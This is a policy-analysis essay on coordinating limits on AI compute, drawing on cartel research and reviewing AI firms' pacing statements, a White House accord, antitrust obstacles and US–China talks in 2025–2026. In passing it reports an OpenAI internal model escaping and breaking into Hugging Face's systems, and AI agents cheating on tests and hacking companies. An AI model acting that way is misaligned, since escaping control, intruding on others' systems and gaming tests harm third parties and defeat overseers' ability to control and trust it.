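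Supplier states could penalize countries that stay outside an agreement by selling chips only to members, as Scher and colleagues propose. Most countries would then lose more by refusing to join than they would gain by training freely. China would be the main exception, since it makes some of its own chips and already faces export controls. Easing those controls in return for inspections would give it a reason to join, but would also let it build up compute it could use if it later left.

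An AI agreement would need a different rule from the one requiring coverage of two-thirds of consumption. The five American hyperscalers alone own 71% of the world's AI compute, so under that rule an agreement could take effect without China. Naming the parties that must join would solve this problem, but it would give each of them a veto.

### What cartels reveal about the number of parties

Four agreements are too few to separate the effect of group size from other factors. There is more evidence on cartels, whose members also agree to restrain themselves and usually cannot ask a court to enforce the agreement. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of private cartels, some legal and some not. Cartels lasted about five years on average across the studies, with averages for individual samples ranging from 3.7 to 10 years. Many collapsed within a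 year, while others lasted for decades. The ten-year average came from Japanese export cartels that had their government's active support.

The number of members in a cartel is a poor predictor of how long it will last. In one American sample, 52% of the cartels with ten or fewer firms lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of the larger ones. With only 28 larger cartels in the sample, that gap could easily be due to chance. Another American study found that cartels with more members lasted significantly longer. A study of international cartels found the opposite, but its result was not statistically significant. Individual cartels show no clear pattern either. Four cement companies kept a cartel going for 40 years, while railway cartels in the American Midwest, with three or four members, lasted 1.7 years on average. Two cartels of Swedish brewers lasted 29 years on average, although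 their membership ranged from 23 to 193.

The number of members may still matter despite these results. Levenstein and Suslow point out that two or three firms may be able to keep prices high without a formal agreement, in which case they never appear in the data. Prosecutors may also find large cartels more easily. And high prices can keep weak firms in business, so a cartel's success may increase its membership. Trade associations usually helped to run cartels with many members, and an inspectorate might similarly help a large compute agreement.

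The members' combined market share is a more consistent predictor. Three studies found that cartels lasted longer when this share was larger, and the result was statistically significant in at least two. This favours including the cloud owners in a compute agreement, even though this adds parties, because they own far more compute than the five leading developers use.

The reasons cartels collapse also suggest that coverage matters. The table uses Paul Eckbo's, James Griffin's and Suslow's studies of international cartels, which the review covers.

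| Study | Cartels | Cheating or disagreement | New competitors or substitutes | War, government action or other outside causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, smaller sample | 23 | 43% | 26% | 30% |
| Griffin | 54 | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Suslow | 71 | 24% | 15% | 61% |

Griffin's figures add up to more than 100% because some cartels had several causes of failure. The Second World War accounts for many of the outside causes. In Levenstein and Suslow's detailed case studies of 19 industries, the most common cause of failure was new competitors, which ended just over a third of the cartels. Firms outside a compute agreement could pose a similar threat, though they would need chips as well as a reason to enter.

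Cartels that lasted often agreed on how to adjust to changing conditions. Members of a citric acid cartel in the 1990s compared sales every month. A company that exceeded its quota for the year had to buy from one that had fallen short. A similar rule could require a developer that exceeded its compute quota to rent the excess to the others, which would correct the imbalance without restarting the race.

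*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found that international cartels with such compensation schemes were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to collapse. It concluded that "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." This does not show that punishment is harmful, because cheating could have caused both the punishment and the collapse, and cartels whose threats deterred cheating would not have had to punish anyone. An older case suggests that a producer may break an agreement once the threat of punishment disappears. When the First World War stopped German bromine producers from exporting, the American company Dow began selling in the markets it had agreed to leave to them.

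### Selected successes and small groups that failed

Historians are more likely to study a treaty that governments signed than one they failed to draft, so a list of famous agreements makes success look more common than it is. The cartel evidence gives some idea of the size of this bias, since cartels in the detailed case studies lasted 14 years on average, compared with roughly four to ten in the broader samples. A few very long cartels explain much of the difference, as the median in the case studies was only six years.

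An agreement may also have achieved less than its duration suggests. Some cartels formally existed for years with little effect on prices. The naval powers were eager to save money in 1922, so they would probably have built fewer battleships than planned even without a treaty. The INF Treaty remained in force for at least a decade after Russia, by the American account, started to break it.

Some of the clearest failures involved very few parties. In 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons. It offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and to give up its bombs once controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An American lead in AI could produce the same disagreement, with the United States wanting inspections in China before slowing down and China wanting the United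 States to slow down first.

The 1927 naval conference failed even though its three participants had already agreed to limit their battleships. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones with heavier guns. The two countries had accepted equality in principle but could not agree on how to measure it. AI developers could have a similar argument over whether to count chips, H100 equivalents or training runs, since each measure would favour different firms.

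Agreements among small groups of private firms have failed too. A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, lasted only from January to November 1990 because one major producer refused to raise its prices. A small group has fewer members to persuade, but it may have no one to replace a member that refuses. If OpenAI or Google rejected a limit that the other leading developers accepted, the limit would leave out more than a quarter of the five firms' compute.

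## What the AI firms did in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 the leading AI firms built much larger clusters, while their executives and staff made increasingly urgent calls for a way to slow down together. By the end of September 2026, the heads of four laboratories had endorsed pacing, and six companies had signed a safety accord with President Trump. None of these joint steps is known to limit compute. Development slowed only where a single firm decided to delay its own model.

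### Spending and the record for the largest site

Three of the largest cluster owners report capital spending by calendar year. All three increased it by more than half in 2025 and planned another large increase for 2026.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Plan for 2026, as of early that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $83 billion | $131 billion | About $200 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $53 billion | $91 billion | $175–185 billion |
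| Meta | $39 billion | $72 billion | $115–135 billion |

Amazon's figures include warehouses and delivery equipment, so they overstate its spending on AI. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Brookings. The three plans for 2026 total about $500 billion, or three quarters of what the Carnegie Endowment expected the biggest American technology companies to spend on clusters that year.

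OpenAI and Anthropic rent their clusters, so the compute they use is a better guide to their growth than their capital spending. At the end of 2025 the two were using about 2.9 million H100e. They would have had 1.8 million if their compute had grown only as fast as the world's stock that year.

The record for the largest site also changed hands often. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed six changes of owner in eleven months. Amazon took the record from SpaceXAI in June 2025, lost it to Microsoft in October and regained it in December. It then lost the record to Meta, regained it, and lost it again by the end of May 2026. Epoch AI later revised its figures for Meta's Prometheus site, which removed Meta from the list. That leaves three changes in 2025 and a fourth in mid-June 2026, when SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 overtook Amazon's site.

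The record changed hands four times in a year, but clusters take too long to build for firms to have been responding to each other's moves. Microsoft held the record for only ten weeks before Amazon regained it, and Amazon must have ordered the chips and started the buildings well before Microsoft took the lead. SpaceXAI needed about eight months to go from no working chips at Colossus 2 to 280,000 H100e. Meta's Louisiana site was under observation by late 2024, and Epoch AI's June table showed no computing there in December 2026. When several owners each add capacity in large steps, the record will change hands even if they ignore one another.

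### Racing or customer demand

A firm whose customers want more computing would build more clusters even if it had no rivals, so high spending is weak evidence of racing. Firms responding to a competitor when demand had not changed would be better evidence.

| Evidence | If customers drive decisions | If rivals drive decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of new orders for chips | Orders follow a rise in bookings or rental prices | Orders follow a rival's announcement, with bookings unchanged |
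| Use of the chips | Mostly running models for paying customers | Mostly training and experiments |
| Spare capacity | The owner rents it out, even to a competitor | The owner keeps it from competitors |
| Testing before release | Takes as long however close the rivals are | Gets shorter when a rival is about to release |

Outsiders cannot make the first comparison because firms do not publish monthly bookings and chip orders. The second comparison is also difficult because the estimates of each developer's compute combine training with inference.

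The rental market looks more like a response to demand. SpaceXAI leased all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor. A firm that wanted to train the best model above all else probably wouldn't have done that. Google also rents chips to several of its rivals.

The evidence on testing suggests more haste. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months earlier. In company emails, executives asked for faster model testing, and the testing went ahead without adequate security checks. The account does not establish whether they were hurrying to beat a rival, to serve customers, or both.

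Some executives and researchers have cited rivals as the reason not to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that reaching superintelligence too slowly was the greater risk. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that no one in the race was willing to stop alone. His colleague Jason Wolfe said that competition rewards whichever company or country moves fastest and accepts the most risk.

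A firm that wants to move fast anyway can use its competitors as an excuse. Zuckerberg's remark is more persuasive because he was justifying spending to his own shareholders. Even so, competition and expected demand are hard to separate as motives. Customers can switch to a better model, so a firm's demand forecast already depends on how far ahead it expects its rivals to be.

### From a conditional offer to a shared call for pacing

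On 4 June 2026 Anthropic made the most specific offer of restraint by any leading developer. Its paper *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, described how much of the company's research its models were already doing. One of them, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems in May. Favaro and Clark thought AI systems might eventually design their successors without human help, and that people could lose control of them.

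The company said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. This would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree in advance what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark thought verification would be harder than for missiles, because training runs are easier to hide than silos, and a firm that secretly continued could take the lead.

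In game theory terms, Anthropic was describing a situation in which it wanted reassurance, rather than one in which it would cheat whatever the others did. But the means of verification did not exist, so the offer required nothing of it at the time. Anthropic could have paused alone immediately, but Favaro and Clark argued that this would accomplish much less, because it would change which company led without starting wider deliberation.

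Within days, OpenAI called for an international body. It has also said that democratic processes, rather than individual laboratories, should decide the pace of progress. Both companies made a slowdown depend on institutions that did not yet exist, although Anthropic also stated what it expected to do once they did.

In *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, employees of frontier AI labs asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the number of signatories at 1,224, while another version of the statement gave 1,171.

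An early count found 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. These were about 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of their employees, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Support was stronger among senior people than among staff overall. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Meta's chief scientist. SpaceXAI was the only leading developer that thezvi found conspicuously absent. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, though OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

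Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, thought the effort could start with just the United States and China. He expected a commitment from those two to sway other countries. His idea is close to the two-government council in the 2025 draft treaty, except that he relied on influence and the treaty also provides for sanctions.

State legislators wanted the firms to act sooner. On 3 September, the five lead sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The sponsors asked all frontier laboratories to start negotiating a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and to let third parties verify it. They wanted pacing to continue until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities. They did not propose a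 compute threshold, a timetable or a penalty, and they said the framework should not replace government action.

On 12 September, the leaders of all the main laboratories except Meta endorsed a slower pace. According to Berkowitz, Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m., Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Musk's support was the most surprising, since he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls and his employees had been missing from the July statement.

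Amodei said Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees', including offices, badges and company laptops. According to Huamani and Chan, Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could help detect a breach of a future agreement, but they would not slow AI development by themselves.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed what the White House called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Musk for SpaceXAI. The six companies are the five leading developers and Nvidia, the main designer of their chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own three of the six sites at or near frontier scale, did not sign.

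Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe the main terms:

- **Internal controls.** Each company would adopt "robust internal controls". Duball adds that these include monitoring what models can do and whether they behave as intended, giving oversight staff enough authority, and preventing models from hacking other systems.
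- **Outside audits.** An independent auditor would assess whether the controls were working.
- **Board oversight.** A committee of each company's board would review the reports of internal and external auditors.

None of the reported terms limits compute, training runs, new clusters or the pace of releases. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) likewise describes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. A company could keep all these commitments and still double its compute each year. It could also choose its own auditor, since no reported term requires the six companies to share one.

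The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Zuckerberg said the business leaders had drafted the principles themselves. Companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures.

The accord could still be a first step towards a compute limit. Auditors who know how a company controls its models could later check how much compute it uses, and the signatories agreed that it might make sense to write the commitments into law over time. But Trump said the same day that he would never stifle the technology's growth, which makes such a limit unlikely under his administration.

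Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort and promised to name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Clayton would also lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and other groups. Trump said its purpose was to keep America in the lead. The appointment gave the companies someone to report to, but Trump did not announce any power to inspect them or any penalty for breaking the accord.

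### Competition law

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more demanding arrangement, in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, which would pause related work too. They would all resume only after analysing the danger and taking adequate precautions. Alaga and Schuett considered four versions and concluded that competition law was an especially important obstacle.

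The table applies American competition law to their four versions and adds the closest parallel from 2026.

| Version | Who decides to pause | Risk under competition law | Closest parallel in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer, under public pressure | Low, if there is no understanding with rivals | OpenAI's halt to a model's rollout in September |
| Pausing agreement | The developers together | High | The framework that the state legislators requested |
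| Mutual auditor | Developers agree to pause if a shared auditor finds a danger | High, unless a government requires it | The accord's outside audits, though they carry no duty to pause |
| Pausing requirement | Lawmakers or a regulator | Little for a firm that obeys the law | Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to force a pause |

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals almost automatically, including those to fix prices or cut output. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach called the rule of reason. Under this rule, developers could defend a shared safety test more easily than a promise to train fewer models.

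Good intentions alone do not make an agreement between competitors legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court held, in effect, that competitors cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

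Having few parties might help a compute agreement succeed, but it would also increase the agreement's effect on the market, and therefore the legal risk. If thirty small developers agreed to delay their models, customers could still buy from the five leaders, but they would have no equally good alternative if the leaders agreed to a delay.

On 21 September, nine days after the laboratory leaders endorsed pacing, Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit that accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Courts generally require evidence of an actual agreement, and public statements in favour of the same idea may not be enough. Even a weak case could still discourage talks, because private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

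AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration dismissed the request as an attempt by the companies to protect themselves from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that sought safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time.

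Most of the specialists questioned by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, also opposed an exemption. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes them anonymously and does not say how many took part. The most common view was that existing law could handle legitimate cooperation but that guidance would help. Companies could ask the FTC for an advisory opinion, or describe their plan to the Justice Department, which would say in a "business review letter" whether it intended to sue. One contributor warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

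Among the others, one thought a body that sets industry standards could address safety within current law. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that developers had already shown they would not put safety first. A third, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting agencies weigh competition against safety at all, arguing that agencies lack the expertise and might then be asked to consider many other social goals.

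A business review letter states only the Justice Department's own intentions, so subscribers could still sue. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the damages that registered research ventures and standards bodies can face, which could help developers share safety research, but it was not written for agreements to slow products down. Firms that want a binding joint limit would therefore probably need either an exemption from Congress or a law that imposes the limit on all firms, including those that refused to join.

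Competition law only partly explains the lack of a limit. It does not stop a developer from delaying its own models or admitting evaluators, and Altman himself said that companies need not wait for an exemption before working on safety. The law mainly keeps firms from coordinating, which would reassure each one that its rivals were slowing down too.

### Share offerings and investors

Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to sell shares to the public, in offerings that could have broken records. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went ahead, although its chief executive had led the calls for pacing. In its prospectus, Duball notes, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its models.

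A listed company can slow down, but it has to explain the cost to shareholders who bought its stock expecting growth. Google and Meta already face that pressure. Their founders hold enough votes to resist shareholders' demands, but a falling share price can still make it harder to pay staff in stock and raise money for new clusters.

Companies also have bills they must pay in full even when they slow down. Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI alone is worth up to $15 billion a year, so Anthropic could owe about $1.7 billion in rent during a six-week delay like the one Amodei disclosed. It could still use the chips to serve customers, so not all of that money would be wasted. A limit on training is therefore easier for investors to accept than a limit on all computing, which would leave firms paying for chips they could not use.

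If OpenAI slowed down and Anthropic did not, investors could also move their money to Anthropic. A joint limit would reduce this threat among the signatories, but investors could still back a new developer, which could train on the compute that the five leaders left unused. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) likewise notes that other forces were still pushing for acceleration even as the main laboratories agreed.

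### Whether the firms meant it

David Sacks, a former Trump official, responded to the September statements by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, their calls were either a bid for "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, or a political manoeuvre before the election. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

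The companies could benefit from some forms of pacing. A licensing system with high fixed costs would burden small developers more than large ones. An agreement that froze everyone's compute would preserve the present ranking and save the leaders billions of dollars on new chips. Other rules would hurt the leaders most. For example, a cap on the largest training runs would bind OpenAI and Google long before it affected a small developer, and would let followers catch up. A proposal is therefore more credible if the companies making it would give up more than their smaller competitors.

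By that test, the September accord is weak evidence of sincerity, because it requires little that large companies would find difficult. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting so much faith in self-policing. Elham Tabassi, who directs AI policy research at Brookings, said the proposed evaluators' access would be voluntary and controlled by the companies until they make firm, public commitments.

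OpenAI and Anthropic can cite some real sacrifices. OpenAI gave up a share offering in 2026, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said the next day that pacing sometimes meant not training a model. Anthropic accepted its six-week delay while its rivals were close. These steps partly answer Sacks's dare. But companies also delay products that are not ready, and releasing a model that might hack its customers would be expensive. The delays would be better evidence of restraint if the models had already met the firms' own safety standards.

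The employees' statement is harder to explain as a business strategy. It asked for tools that governments could use to slow the signatories' employers down, and many signatories would lose money if AI companies became less valuable. But the request asked little of them, because it committed nobody to using the tools. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the statement as too mild because he thought it presented a technology that could wipe out humanity as an opportunity needing extra care. In his view, phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers think of today's security problems when many signatories had much worse disasters in mind.

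thezvi, who shared many of Soares's fears, defended the vagueness because it brought in people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. A stronger text would have had fewer signatures. The same trade-off may explain the accord, since Trump, Musk and Amodei could all sign a promise of internal controls but disagreed about whether the government should slow anything down.

Firms that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption may be sincere, despite Ferguson's doubts. A company that wants to slow down but fears being overtaken would welcome either a law that binds everyone or permission to make a binding agreement, but a company that wants protection from new competitors might ask for the same two things. One sign of the firms' motives would be whether they accepted an exemption that was narrow, temporary and supervised by an outside body.

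### How much the small number explains

Having so few leading firms made some of these events easier. Four laboratory leaders could endorse one essay in a day, and the president could host the heads of the main companies at a single lunch. Organising fifty developers would have taken longer, and more of them might have declined to take part.

The number of leading developers barely changed, so it cannot explain the timing of the joint calls to slow down. The same five developers led the industry in December 2025, when they were not making such calls. Other things changed in 2026. AI systems took over more of AI research, and OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face shortly before employees published their statement. The state legislators cited AI agents that had cheated on tests and hacked companies. An Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning a few days before Amodei's essay. Data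 centres had become unpopular, and congressional elections were less than two months away.

Each of these could have pushed the firms towards cooperation whether there were five of them or twenty. We can't check this, because there is no comparison case with the same incidents and politics but more leading developers. The White House meeting is especially hard to attribute to the small number of firms, since the president brought them together and they had reasons to stay on good terms with him.

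The record is equally limited evidence that a few rivals must race. The firms kept adding chips after September 2026, but mostly at sites they had begun long before. Their decisions to start, enlarge or cancel sites after that month will be better evidence of whether the calls for pacing changed their building plans. Most of the capacity added through those decisions will not be running until 2027 or 2028.

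## What governments did in 2025 and 2026

By early December 2026 no government had adopted a binding limit on how much compute its own frontier developers could hold or use. The United States restricted China's access to chips, loosened those restrictions, and then tightened them again. China drafted controls on its AI exports. The two presidents met three times in 2026 and agreed to talk about AI, but announced no limit on chips, clusters or training runs.

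| Date | Measure | Status | What it does to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | American AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced, repealed in November 2026 | Would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide |
| January 2026 | American permission to sell H200 chips to China | In force, with few orders | Could enlarge China's stock |
| September 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | Nothing |
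| October 2026 | Chinese controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft | Restricts some exports of cluster technology |
| November 2026 | American rule on rented compute | In force | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips abroad |
| November 2026 | US–China understanding on military AI | Political promise | Nothing |

### American controls on chips

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last weeks. It would have sorted countries into tiers, with different licensing rules for each, and controlled the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not repeal most of it until November 2026, as Morrison Foerster explains. For those 18 months, companies were unsure which parts still applied.

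Chip controls also became part of trade bargaining. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, and that summer it allowed them again. Fortune (2025) observed that Trump seemed to be using the controls as "tools for economic dealmaking". In October 2025 the two governments agreed to a freeze, under which the United States suspended a rule extending its restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms, and China paused new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. According to TBPN Digest (2025), former National Security Council official Chris McGuire thought both sides were pulling back from further escalation, but that the freeze helped China catch up more than it helped the United States.

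In January 2026 the administration lifted its ban on selling H200 chips to China. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million of them, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. That would be about twice the compute that all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Few of those orders seem to have become sales. Around the time of Trump's May visit to Beijing, an opinion article in The Washington Times reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had testified that no sale was final and that Chinese policy stood in the way. The American government would also collect a 25% export tax on any sale. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had still placed few orders because it was trying to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

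Chinese companies may also have had less need for H200s while they could rent newer chips abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 will help to test this. If H200 orders rise as rented compute becomes scarce, companies were probably renting chips instead of buying H200s.

Without a licence, data centres can now rent only limited amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. The rule sets the limit in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it about 16,000 TPP. The threshold is 12 million TPP, so

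12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

This limit is about one two-thousandth the size of Colossus 2. Running at 40% of their peak, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The rule counts data centres together if operators have networked them to work as one. Chinese companies could still rent smaller amounts at many unconnected sites, but they would need more than 1,300 sites to keep the roughly 1 million H100e they were estimated to rent in 2026.

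Data centres that were serving Chinese companies before the rule took effect have 90 days to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future chip purchases. An operator with no plans to expand might have little to lose by not complying. The government is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be among the main points of dispute.

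BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issues export controls, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A week later, the Commerce Department blacklisted seven Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company it had been investigating for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium Group, the department had delayed action against Megaspeed for months, despite pressure from Bessent and others. Even officials within one government disagreed about how firmly to enforce the controls, which makes both threats to tighten them and promises to lift them less believable.

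### China's controls on its own technology

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

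There had been earlier signs of such a policy. In August, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) quoted Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University on rumours that Chinese officials were considering whether to keep foreigners from using the country's most advanced models.

The Chinese draft restricts what leaves the country, so a Chinese developer could build a cluster of any size at home without breaching it. American chip controls likewise don't limit the size of clusters that American developers build at home. Both governments have shown that they can regulate AI technology to keep it from others, as nuclear exporters did with their technology in the 1970s, but neither has yet used those powers to slow its own companies.

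### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Ten days before the Washington summit, the Atlantic Council published *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose headline continues, more hopefully, "Don't count them out either." The article noted that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda.

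In Washington, the US and China established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the talks a dialogue on "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The White House did not define an incident, according to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. At talks before the summit, the Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

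The channel could be useful in an emergency. For instance, if an American model broke into Chinese computers on its own, American officials could explain that nobody had ordered an attack. The two countries currently have no agreed limit on compute, but if they set one later, each could also use the channel to raise a suspected breach.

American officials quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Within a week of the summit, Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety as he announced his voluntary accord with six American companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). His position is compatible with a channel used only for emergencies, but it leaves little room to use the dialogue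 to prepare a joint limit.

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military actions on its own. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That phrase is vague, and the safeguards Bessent described concerned military use.

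The military promise extends one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. Military leaders probably want to keep both promises anyway, since few commanders would choose to give up control of their forces. The promises are therefore weak evidence that the two countries would accept a limit that requires them to sacrifice something. Outsiders also have no obvious way to check whether a human made a particular decision.

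The presidents disagreed about regulation at the same meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. The American rule on rented compute took effect on the day of the meeting. Bessent told an interviewer that competition would not affect the military agreement, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models.

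These meetings give some support to both halves of the Atlantic Council's headline. Three summits in seven months produced no commitment on compute, which supports the doubtful half. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who considered farm trade much easier to advance than AI or chip controls but added that easier deals could build trust. After the Washington summit, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) quoted Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level talks could make relations more durable than the two leaders' personal friendship could. A compute agreement would need years of such technical work. The presidents plan to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

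### How unequal compute complicates a bargain

The United States has far more compute than China, so the two would disagree about what a fair limit looks like. A simple bargaining model shows where a deal might be possible. Let p be China's chance of winning the race if there is no agreement, and let r be the chance that the race ends in a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing. Under an agreement there is no disaster, China gets a share b of the benefits, and the United States gets the rest. Then

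China accepts if b ≥ (1 − r) × p

The United States accepts if b ≤ 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − p)

If the risk of disaster is 10% and China has a 20% chance of winning, China would accept any share of the benefits of at least 18%, and the United States would concede up to 28%. A deal is therefore possible, but neither of the two simplest formulas would produce it. Dividing the benefits in proportion to compute, using Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1, would give China only 10%, and dividing them equally would give it 50%.

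The gap between the smallest share China would accept and the largest the United States would concede always equals r, the risk of disaster as both governments see it. Unequal compute changes which shares are acceptable but not the size of that gap. If both governments put the risk at only 1%, they would have to agree on a share for China between 19.8% and 20.8%, and a small disagreement about either country's prospects could end the talks.

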